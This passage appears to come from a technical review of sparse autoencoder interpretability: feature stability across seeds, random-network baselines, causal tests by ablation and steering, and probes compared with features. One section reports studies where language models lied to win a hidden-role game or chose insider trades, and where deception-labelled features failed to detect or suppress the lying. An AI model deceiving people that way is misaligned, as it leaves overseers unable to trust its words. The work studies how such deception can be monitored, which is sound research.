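In the GPT-2 experiment, the share of unstable features fell during training, then levelled off at about 8% with 10 billion tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested separately how well a dictionary performs and whether it contains the same features. They trained four autoencoder designs on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each dictionary with one trained on 500 million.

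Performance depended little on the amount of data. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to its level after 500 million. In one ReLU dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, classifiers that used only the best feature for each concept were right 75.6% of the time with 5 million tokens and 80.5% with 500 million, while the average label score rose from 0.703 to 0.712. Other measures, including absorption, varied without a clear pattern.

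The features themselves kept getting closer to those of the larger run. The table gives results for two designs on Gemma-2-2B. One is BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that works on whole batches of tokens. "Same partner" means the encoder and decoder assignments agree, and "strict match" also applies the 0.7 threshold.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, strict match |
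|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Being paired is weak evidence that two features are alike. In one pair, the feature from the smaller run was labeled as being about medical topics, particularly cancer, and its partner as being about mathematical expressions and code. In two of the three example pairs from Ghosh and colleagues, both features have the same number in their dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same random weights. The table therefore probably shows the effect of changing the data while keeping the seed fixed, and runs with different seeds might agree less. The table also doesn't show how well two 500-million-token runs would match each other.

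### Dictionary size, training text and design

In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, larger dictionaries had a smaller share of features in common across seeds. Size also affects what counts as one feature. Paulo and Belrose note, in connection with *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), that a second, "meta" autoencoder can break features down into more specific ones, and that several narrower features in a large dictionary may replace a single feature in a small one. A user might get one slice of legal questions from a small dictionary but separate slices for contracts, statutes and court rulings from a large one, each with a different error rate, and neither division would be wrong.

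Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, tested whether unfamiliar training text makes features unstable. They had each language model write text with no prompt, then trained autoencoders from two seeds on that text and on other collections. In Pythia-2.8B, 29% of features matched across seeds with the model's own text, 22% with each of two instruction collections, and 13% with a third. But ordinary web text did as well or better, and the model's own text did not give the highest share in any of the five models on which they made that comparison.

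Differences between models were much larger. With the Pile, a public text collection, the share ranged from 11% in Llama 3.1 8B to 58% in Llama 3.2 1B. Each figure comes from a single pair of seeds, so a gap of one or two percentage points means little.

The autoencoder's design has a clear effect. Gerasimov and colleagues obtained these results, among others, on GPT-2 with a fixed dictionary size. Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces, and JumpReLU is the design with learned thresholds.

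| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The older ReLU design is the worst at reconstruction but the most reproducible, which helps explain why early studies with small ReLU dictionaries reported that over 90% of features matched. JumpReLU reconstructs as well as the larger TopK setting and has a third as many unstable features, but it uses a few more active features per token.

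Part of the reason why design matters may lie in how the encoder handles overlapping directions. Suppose two features fire together with activations $z_1$ and $z_2$, their directions have length 1 and similarity $\rho$, and together they rebuild $x$ exactly. If the encoder reuses the decoder's directions and has no constant term, it computes

$$d_1 \cdot x = z_1 + \rho z_2$$

which equals $z_1$ only if $\rho = 0$. This design therefore pushes features that fire together towards right angles. A constant of $-\rho z_2$ would cancel the excess if $z_2$ hardly varied, and separate encoder weights can cancel it for any $z_2$, so freer designs can keep directions that overlap. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, derive the general version and report that autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M followed the predicted pattern. Two designs could thus give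 the same pair of concepts different directions even with the same seed.

Users with enough compute for several training runs can also combine the features from those runs into a more reproducible dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several seeds, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear and briefly retrained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary.

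### Comparisons with random networks

A feature may reappear in every run because it reflects something in the text rather than anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels. In many settings, particularly with larger models, the scores were similar to those for trained models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

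The likely reason is that even an untrained network receives the same vector each time a word occurs. A feature can therefore pick out "papers" or "tasks", as some in the random models did, and such features are easy to label. So a good label score is poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. In trained models, but not in random ones, features fired on a wider variety of tokens in later layers than in earlier ones, and Heap and colleagues do not conclude that the features of trained models are meaningless. A random model's feature that fires on "papers" will still find documents containing that word, but so will an ordinary word search.

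When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2, the share of features that were stable from one autoencoder to another was much smaller than for the trained model, although feature labels could still score well.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used trained language models and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. One version froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, another kept each direction's similarity to its starting value at 0.8 or higher, and a third froze the encoder weights. The table gives results for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The single-feature column shows the accuracy of classifiers that use only the best feature for each concept, where guessing would score 50%. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as a city's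 country, without altering others.

| Version | Variance explained | Single-feature accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random | 78.5% | 65.9% | 0.73 |
| Directions frozen | 57.0% | 69.2% | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 47.5% | 63.8% | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random versions match fully trained ones, but they use the best random version for each measure, and no single random version does well on all of them. In their significance tests, which also covered a second layer and Llama-3-8B, the fully trained versions did better in 21 of 30 comparisons of single-feature accuracy and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing.

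A "near random" direction can still point substantially toward a concept. For example, a direction made of 0.8 times its random start and 0.6 times a perpendicular concept direction stays within the limit, and its similarity to the concept is 0.6. The encoder was also free to learn, so it is not very surprising that these features had an average label score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 after full training. Freezing the encoder is the more relevant test for choosing or slicing data, because those uses depend on where features fire. This version had the lowest single-feature accuracy, at 63.8%, and only about 30% of its features had label scores above 0.7. That accuracy is still well above guessing, but among 73,728 random features, some will line up with almost any concept, so finding one that does is weak evidence that training discovered the concept.

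Another experiment by Korznikov and colleagues is more worrying for anyone looking for rare concepts. They made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Real activations may behave differently, and the researchers present their results as a criticism of how autoencoders are evaluated rather than a verdict on the method.

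### What a new seed would change for a user

These comparisons cover features and benchmark scores. The consequences for a selected training set, a slice or an audit are inferred from those results, not measured directly.

Diversity-based data selection is the use most likely to work as well with a new seed, because it doesn't depend on labels. Ghosh and colleagues found that dictionaries with few strict matches can still perform similarly, which makes it more plausible that a second autoencoder could choose different examples and do equally well. But Yang and colleagues' rule gives a feature that fires once the same weight as any other, so unstable features for word fragments could affect the choice of data far more than they affect reconstruction. Settling this would require selecting data with two seeds, training a model on each subset and comparing the models.

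A named slice depends more on the choice of dictionary. A second dictionary might select different questions, or have no matching feature, and the estimated error rate for the named topic would change, even though the model's marks on a saved list of questions don't depend on any dictionary. Comparing the questions on which two matched features fire would test this more directly than comparing the features' directions.

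An autoencoder trained with a new seed could reveal a fault that an audit missed, but it can't invalidate one that someone has confirmed by prompting the model. Searching several dictionaries reduces the risk of missing a feature, though the nine Pythia runs suggest that this risk falls slowly. Keeping only the features that appear in every run would leave a more trustworthy set, but it could discard a rare feature that the auditor needs.

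## Do features track what the model does, or only what the text says?

A feature can fire exactly where its label says, and reappear each time the autoencoder is retrained with a different seed, without influencing what the model does next. People make three different claims about a "fraud" feature, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that it fires on texts about fraud, which requires checking it on texts sorted by topic but not looking at the model's behaviour. The second is that it predicts fraud by the model, which requires a record of what the model did and a test on new prompts. The third is that it helps cause the fraud, which requires changing the feature and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

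### Changing a feature while the model runs

To ablate feature $i$, a researcher runs the model up to the layer where the autoencoder reads, computes the feature's activation, and removes its contribution:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The remaining layers then run on $x'$, and the researcher compares the output with the output of an ordinary run. If the feature was already zero on this prompt, the edit changes nothing. Some researchers set the feature to its average activation instead of zero.

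Steering adds the feature's direction, whether or not the feature was active:

$$x' = x + s\, d_i$$

The strength $s$ is often a multiple of the feature's highest recorded activation. A negative $s$ pushes against the direction.

A change in output after either edit doesn't prove much by itself, because any large enough edit disrupts a model. The simplest control is to make an edit of the same size in a random direction. If the model also stops lying after the random edit, the effect isn't specific to the feature. Random directions may have little effect on later layers, so a stricter control is an edit of the same size using another real feature that is active on the same token. Researchers also need to check for general damage, since a model that produces only gibberish would stop lying too.

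### Reading and writing are separate

A feature's encoder weights determine when it fires, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to the model's activations. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) predicts a feature's effect from the weights alone, by multiplying its decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens (logits). One feature in Gemma-2-9B raises the scores of "freezer", "ice" and "frozen", and another raises "your" in several languages.

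Liu and Deng counted a feature as tied to particular tokens if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and similar representations in the model, and its scores were concentrated on few tokens. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma models met these criteria, averaged across layers. That share depends on thresholds set at the median of one layer, so it is weak evidence of how many features are meaningful.

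The ablation test is more informative. Liu and Deng ablated 100 of these features per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on the prompt that activated it most. As a control for each one, they ablated a feature of matched size that fired at the same position but had failed the token test. Across 16 sets, the token feature changed the logit of its own top token more than the control did in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the token features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. This confirms that the weights predict which token a feature pushes. It doesn't show that the control features matter less overall, because the test only measured the effect on a token chosen for the other feature.

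Some features instead affect attention, the mechanism by which one token draws information from others. Removing a feature identified from the weights as directing a token's attention changed that attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing its control. A feature can therefore matter even if it promotes no recognisable word.

What a feature tracks also depends on its layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, features in early layers mostly recognised input tokens, while those in late layers promoted output tokens. An early-layer feature is probably a better guide to what the text says than to what the model will do.

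*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows that a feature can match a concept's direction without ever firing for that concept. Bal trained a toy model to store 32 known concepts in 8 dimensions, then trained autoencoders with 128 features on its activations. The model represented 22 of the concepts well. A concept counted as recovered if some feature's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 to it, ignoring the sign. Bal then presented each concept on its own 500 times. In a good TopK autoencoder, all 22 concepts were recovered, but two of the matched features never fired when their concept was present. Bal calls such features causally inert.

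The toy model stored some pairs of concepts in opposite directions, for example $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. If matching ignores the sign, one feature with the direction $(1, 0)$ matches both. But its encoder gives 1 for the first concept and −1 for the second, and ReLU turns the −1 into zero. Ablating the feature then does nothing to the second concept, but pushing the feature to a negative value raises it strongly, in one case by 310 times as much as the push moved the other concepts on average. The feature would therefore be useless for detecting the second concept but good for steering it. A matching rule that respected the sign would not have counted these two as recovered.

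The paper's abstract reports a much higher share of inert features, up to 77% of those recovered in a deliberately poor autoencoder. The 77% is 17 of 22 matched pairs, but Bal names only one of the 17 as having reached the 0.90 threshold. After retraining under stricter conditions, 3 of 18 recovered features were inert.

Bal also tested a published GPT-2 dictionary on 83 concepts, each with eight prompts that contained it and eight that didn't. With the threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven matched features never fired. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate. A single feature was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

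### Do discovery scores find the features that matter?

Most searches for a relevant feature start by running many prompts, recording the features and the model's behaviour, and keeping the features that correlate most strongly with that behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested whether changing features found this way has much effect.

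They prove that correlation cannot show, in general, whether an activation affects a model's output. Suppose two activations are equal on every natural prompt, and the output depends only on the second. The first then correlates perfectly with the output, but raising it alone does nothing. A different model whose output depended only on the first would produce the same data, so no statistic computed from those prompts could distinguish the two models. Something similar could happen with real features, because splitting and absorption spread one concept over several features that vary together.

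Anyone with access to the weights can use gradients instead. If $F$ is the output of interest, its gradient $\nabla F(x)$ gives the effect of a small change in each activation. The expected effect of an edit $\Delta$, averaged over prompts, is roughly

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(x) \cdot \nabla F(x)\right]$$

One backward pass per prompt, the same calculation that training uses, is enough to compute it.

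Guo and colleagues compared this estimate with a regression on four models and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. The output was the log-probability of the answer, which the regression predicted from the last token's activations along the feature's direction. The first column below compares the sizes of the two estimates for steering. The other columns show how often each estimate correctly predicted whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the answer's probability.

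| Model | Gradient estimate as a share of the regression's | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The effects of steering by small amounts matched the gradient estimates almost exactly, so the regression typically overstated the effect by a factor of more than twenty.

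The last column looks worse than chance partly because a prediction of "no change" counted as wrong. The regression used only activations at the last token. On GPT-2 and the Gemma models, it almost entirely missed the effects of about a third of the selected features, nearly all of which never fired at that token. Regressions on activations averaged over all tokens fixed most of this problem but still overstated the effects.

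The choice of method also changes which features a user would pick. Guo and colleagues made 28 comparisons across models and tasks to see how often each method ranked the candidate feature with the largest steering effect first. The discovery score did so in three comparisons and the gradient estimate in 16. In every task and model, sets of up to ten features chosen by gradient also had larger average ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation.

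In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the top-ranked of 39 candidate features barely changed that probability, while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403 with an edit a quarter of the size. The lower-ranked feature had therefore been suppressing the right answer. Guo and colleagues selected this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

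Gradient estimates are reliable only for fairly small edits. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times a feature's maximum activation, the estimates were far off for most features. The Golden Gate Bridge edit used ten times the maximum, and the effects of edits that large need to be tested directly.

### Do better labels mean better steering?

Users can see a feature's label score far more easily than its causal effect, so it would help if the score predicted the effect. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 autoencoders on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each one, they measured how well labels predicted where features fired and how well 100 of its features worked for steering.

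A language model judged whether the steered text expressed the concept ($C$), followed the user's instruction ($I$) and read fluently ($F$), each from 0 to 2. The steering score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Fluent text that strongly expresses the concept but doesn't follow the instruction scores 0. The score therefore measures useful control, and a feature with an effect strong enough to disrupt the model's output scores poorly.

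The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between label scores and steering scores was 0.298, which means that in about 65% of pairs of these autoencoders, the one with the better labels was also better at steering. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, when about 50 features were active per token, and there was no clear correlation at 160 or more.

Wang and colleagues then kept only features that strongly changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. This raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. Both averages are still low on a scale that goes up to 2. They tried several groups of features for each autoencoder and kept the best, so some of the improvement may be luck. Among the selected features, the correlation between steering scores and label scores fell to 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.22.

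Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) also write in their abstract that the correlation can become negative, but the evidence for that is weak. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported a correlation of −0.069, but it was with the percentage improvement from selection, which is naturally larger for autoencoders that start with a low score. Both versions compare whole autoencoders, so they don't show whether the better-labelled of two features in the same autoencoder is better for steering.

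### Deception features on models that lie

Auditors would most like features that reveal deception. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether features with deception labels respond when a model lies to win a game. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to hidden teams. They gave each model an invented transcript of the earlier rounds and told it that it was the secret leader of the Fascist team. The other players then demanded to know its team, and telling the truth would probably lose the game. A law in the game forbade lying, but the incoming president could pardon it.

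DeLeeuw and colleagues found that all 38 models lied at least once, then examined features from Gemma Scope. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate during most of the lies. Only one of the expected features, about secrecy in interactions, activated reliably.

Steering didn't stop the lying either. The experiments used Goodfire's steering tool on Llama 3.3 70B to turn more than 100 deception-related features down to the minimum, and some up as well. In a version of the game with teams of snails and slugs, the model still claimed "I am a Snail" when it led the slugs. The tool did work on other subjects, since turning down a feature about bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

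The result is a useful warning against trusting a label like "deception", but the experiment has several weaknesses. The labels came from texts on which the features fire, and those texts may mostly be about deception. "I am a Liberal" is a lie in this game, but nothing in its wording concerns deception, and a feature for misinformation in the news has little reason to fire on it. The labels might describe text accurately, and the mistake would then be expecting them to describe the model's behavior.

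The secrecy feature needs a comparison with honest play, because the game is about secret roles and the feature may fire just as often when the model tells the truth. Bluffing is also normal in such games, and a model might handle it differently from deceiving a user about something real.

The two tests used different models and dictionaries, so the inactive features in Gemma were not the ones that failed to steer Llama. If several features support a lie together, turning down one at a time leaves the others in place. Goodfire may also have removed the most relevant features from the Llama dictionary. The samples were small, with 2 to 30 trials per model, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

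The researchers got a more positive result when they ignored the feature labels. They gave Llama 70B 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information, sorted its responses by whether it made the trade, and looked for features whose average activation differed between the two groups. In plots of the activations, the trades were separate from the refusals. The most distinctive features had labels such as "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns".

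DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that these features capture ethical decision-making, but the text alone could explain why they separate the two groups. The prompts differed in wording, so a feature could separate the groups by responding to wording that made a trade more likely. A dictionary for the 8B Llama model also separated the groups, although the responses appear to have come from the 70B model. The smaller model's features can't have caused the larger model's choices. With 65,000 features and 149 prompts, some features will also differ between the groups by chance, and only a test on new prompts could rule that out.

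### What the autoencoder leaves out

Lying might also depend on something that no feature in the dictionary represents. The autoencoder splits the model's activations into a reconstruction and a remainder:

$$x = \hat{x} + e$$

The reconstruction error $e$, which *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls dark matter, contains whatever the active features don't account for, including concepts that have no feature and activations too weak to pass a threshold. Subtracting $f_i(x)\, d_i$ leaves $e$ unchanged, and the later layers continue to use it. $e$ would still reach those layers even if every feature were set to zero.

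The part of a model's activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct can determine a behaviour even when it is small, because training penalises errors by their size, regardless of their consequences. Suppose the activations vary along two perpendicular directions, one for the topic, with a variance of 99, and one for whether to answer truthfully, with a variance of 1. An autoencoder that drops the second direction still explains 99% of the variance. If a later layer uses that direction to choose between the truth and a lie, none of the features will reveal the choice. Real autoencoders often leave more than 1% of the variance unexplained, and the fully trained dictionary of Korznikov and colleagues leaves 15%.

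We can look for a behaviour in the remainder by running the model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$. If the model still lies, the features together carry enough information to produce the lie, though that information may be spread over hundreds of them. If it stops lying, the remainder may have carried something essential. But the swap also makes the model worse in general, as the GPT-4 experiment by Gao and colleagues showed, and that alone could have stopped the lying. Adding a random error of the same size as $e$ to $x$ would help to separate the two explanations. Some researchers are also working on guarantees for how closely a reconstruction preserves a model's behaviour.

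An ablation that changes nothing is therefore hard to interpret. The feature may be irrelevant, or the same information may also be present in other features or in the remainder. The steering results of DeLeeuw and colleagues are compatible with any of these explanations.

### Which uses need a causal test?

A feature can help describe a dataset without tracking what the model does. For example, a feature for complaints about late deliveries only has to activate on those complaints. Wang and colleagues expect feature descriptions to remain useful for filtering data, despite their steering results.

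A feature used to warn that a model is about to lie has to predict the lie but doesn't have to cause it. It needs testing on lies about new subjects, and on honest answers about deception, where it should not activate. Evidence that the feature helps cause lying would still be reassuring, because a correlation that comes from the wording of the test prompts may disappear when the wording changes.

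Explaining why a model misbehaves requires an intervention. If adding a "deception" direction makes an honest model lie, this shows that the direction can produce lies, but not that the feature was active when the model lied on its own. This gap is common when researchers steer features to assess released models. Ablating the feature on the prompts where the model misbehaved is a closer test of the explanation. If the goal is only to change the behaviour, steering is the more relevant test, along with checks for damage to the model's other abilities. Bal recommends testing a feature separately for monitoring and for steering, and repeating the tests after retraining the autoencoder.

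## Do features detect a known concept better than simpler methods?

Someone who already knows which concept to look for, and has examples with and without it, doesn't need to search a dictionary for a matching feature. They can train a linear probe, which takes the model's raw activations $x$ and computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so $p$ can serve as the probability that the concept is present. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until these probabilities fit the labels, a method called logistic regression. A feature's encoder also takes a weighted sum of the activations, but its training does not use the labels.

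The probe can also use information that the autoencoder loses. Features could still work better when labels are scarce. A probe with thousands of weights can fit 20 labelled examples perfectly in many different ways, most of which will do badly on new text. A classifier that uses one feature has little more than a threshold to fit, so if the right feature exists, a few examples may be enough to find it.

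The usual score is AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random example with the concept above a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The score doesn't depend on a threshold or on how common the concept is, so a high AUROC doesn't guarantee high precision.

### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared features with simpler methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline made the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball and whether a tweet is happy. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and took the activations at the last token. To test the features, they encoded these activations with Gemma Scope autoencoders, kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to those.

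One study tested whether features would help someone who already has good tools. It simulated a user who tries five standard methods on each dataset, including logistic regression and small neural networks, and picks the one that does best on validation data. The chosen method is then scored on separate test data. The study repeated this with feature-based probes added to the options. With up to 1,024 training examples per dataset, the user picked a feature-based probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding a method can lower the score because validation results are partly luck, so the user sometimes picks a method that does worse on the test data.

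Features should have their best chance when the data are poor, so Kantamneni and colleagues made the tasks harder in four ways:

- They cut the training set to as few as two examples.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- They tested on eight datasets whose texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

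Adding features brought no meaningful average gain at any level of scarcity or imbalance. With wrong labels or changed texts, the validation data would have misled the user, so the researchers compared one feature-based probe directly with logistic regression. The probe gave no overall advantage with wrong labels and often did worse on changed texts.

A feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 at telling whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room". When the researchers translated the sentences into French for one of the changed datasets, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't fire on the French phrase at all. They also had a language model rank the features by relevance and dropped those that seemed irrelevant. This raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the tasks, much less than changing the text had lowered it.

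### Finding errors in the data

Features have labels, so a user can see which ones a classifier relies on and notice problems. Kantamneni and colleagues found two flawed datasets this way. In a collection of human and ChatGPT text, a feature that fired mainly on punctuation separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts usually ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space.

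The other dataset, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or not. One feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences labeled grammatical on which it fired were in fact ungrammatical. Three language models voted on 1,000 sentences and disagreed with 25% of the labels. An earlier check with native speakers had found 13% disagreement, so some of the 25% is probably the models' error.

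Logistic regression led to the same discoveries. The CoLA sentences on which it disagreed with the labels were also mostly mislabelled, and when the researchers ran the ChatGPT classifier over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. But they had already found both problems through features, so it's less clear that anyone using logistic regression alone would have thought to look for them.

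The single CoLA feature also did considerably better than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences. This makes sense because logistic regression was trained on the wrong labels, while the feature's encoder was not. The result comes from only one dataset, but it suggests that features could be useful when labels contain systematic errors rather than the random ones in the main test.

### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

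In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar comparison on a more practical task, detecting whether a user is asking a chatbot for something harmful. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 113-dataset study, so the two results aren't fully independent. The team trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's refusals) that hadn't appeared in training. The test set also included harmless prompts that looked harmful. The researchers expected a probe on a few features to work better on these unfamiliar prompts than a linear probe, which can more easily fit accidental patterns.

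The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single features did much worse and couldn't fit the training prompts. Probes on about 20 features fitted the training prompts and did well on similar ones, but were clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Some of the loss happened in the autoencoder itself. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of $x$ scored only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, so the reconstruction had lost information that mattered mainly when the prompts changed. Smith and colleagues also think harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary might not have helped.

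The comparison is less clear-cut than the scores suggest, for two reasons. First, the linear probe scored 0.999, which left features almost no room to do better. Second, the researchers had used features to clean the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts fired on question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before the final test. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned them and done worse on new prompts.

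The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. They based this on their own results, similar results from other groups, and the shortage of convincing successes after so much investment. They still expected features to help with exploring unexplained failures and debugging datasets.

### Choosing a feature by its label

In both studies, the researchers used labelled examples to pick features, but many users would search for a feature by its label. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested both approaches. It used 500 labels from Gemma Scope for each of four layers in two Gemma models as the concepts to detect. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contained each concept and, for the test, misleading texts that used a related word in a different sense. The table gives the average AUROC for some of the methods. Difference in means scores a text by its activations along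 the line from the average negative example to the average positive one, and bag of words uses only word counts.

| Method | Uses labelled examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | No | 0.929 |
| Feature chosen with labelled examples | Yes | 0.917 |
| Bag of words | Yes | 0.914 |
| Feature chosen by its label | No | 0.695 |

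Each concept was taken from a feature's label, so there was always a feature whose label matched, but that feature still scored 0.695. Choosing a feature instead by how well it separated the 144 training examples closed most of the gap to the linear probe, so most of the loss came from trusting the label. Wu and colleagues also partly blame the labels, which they say often describe particular words and miss broader ideas. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a feature labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors" identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989.

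The test was probably easy for methods that learn from examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training texts and Gemma the negative ones, so these methods could partly learn to recognise which model wrote a text. A method using only word counts scored 0.914. The misleading test texts, which also came from GPT-4o-mini, limit this advantage but don't remove it. The ranking of the methods hardly changed when only about 1% of the texts contained the concept.

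The experiment also shows that labelled examples are now cheap. Each one cost less than \$0.00006 to generate, so 144 cost less than a cent. A user who can describe a concept can therefore usually get a training set for a probe, but a probe trained on artificial text needs checking on real text.

Wu and colleagues found that prompting the model worked best for steering, and that features did worse than difference in means. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), however, argues that autoencoders can beat simple baselines at steering.

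### Where features have done better

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, got better results by using every feature in the dictionary. They summed each feature's activations over all the tokens in a text, set each sum to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on these ones and zeros. On tasks such as detecting toxic comments and harmful prompts, this usually beat a linear probe and a weighted word count. In one comparison on toxic comments in several languages, F1 was 0.85 to 0.90 with every feature, 0.80 to 0.85 with the linear probe and 0.75 to 0.80 with small sets of features.

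A classifier trained on English comments also worked on Spanish, Russian and German ones, though F1 was 15% to 20% lower than after training in the same language. This drop was smaller than the one for the "living room" feature, perhaps because a classifier that uses thousands of features doesn't fail when one of them is tied to English. Using the whole dictionary gave the highest peak scores across languages, but small sets of features with the largest average differences did better on average and varied less.

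The main weakness of the comparison is that the features came from every token, while the linear probe saw only the last one. If an insult occurs early in a long comment, the last token's activations may contain little trace of it. Kantamneni and colleagues had already seen how much this matters. When they took each feature's maximum over the whole text, feature-based probes beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. They then gave the baseline access to every token too, with a probe that learns which tokens to weight most:

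$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot x_s}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$. Training finds $q$, which sets the weights, and $v$, which detects the concept. When this probe was added to the baselines, the features' win rate fell to 8.7%.

Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling, since the two studies also differ in their tasks, chosen features and classifiers. Both studies used Gemma Scope, so the disagreement doesn't come from one having a better set of autoencoders. Comparing the whole-dictionary method with the probe that learns token weights, on the same tasks, would settle much of the disagreement.

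In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on features from four layers of Gemma-2-2B, aiming to detect AI-written text in a way people could inspect. They compared it with a version of Gemma-2-2B that they had fully retrained as a detector. The table gives AUROC as a percentage. "Well-labelled" means the label predicted the feature's activations with a correlation above 0.7, and "adapted" means the researchers trained the autoencoders further on texts from the task. COLING and RAID are public collections of human and AI text.

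| Detector | Like the training texts | New COLING set 1 | New COLING set 2 | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully retrained model | 99.8 | 92.5 | 85.6 | 93.6 |
| All features | 97.1 | 96.2 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Well-labelled features | 95.2 | 93.8 | 88.2 | 93.0 |
| Well-labelled, adapted | 96.9 | 96.8 | 95.3 | 94.5 |
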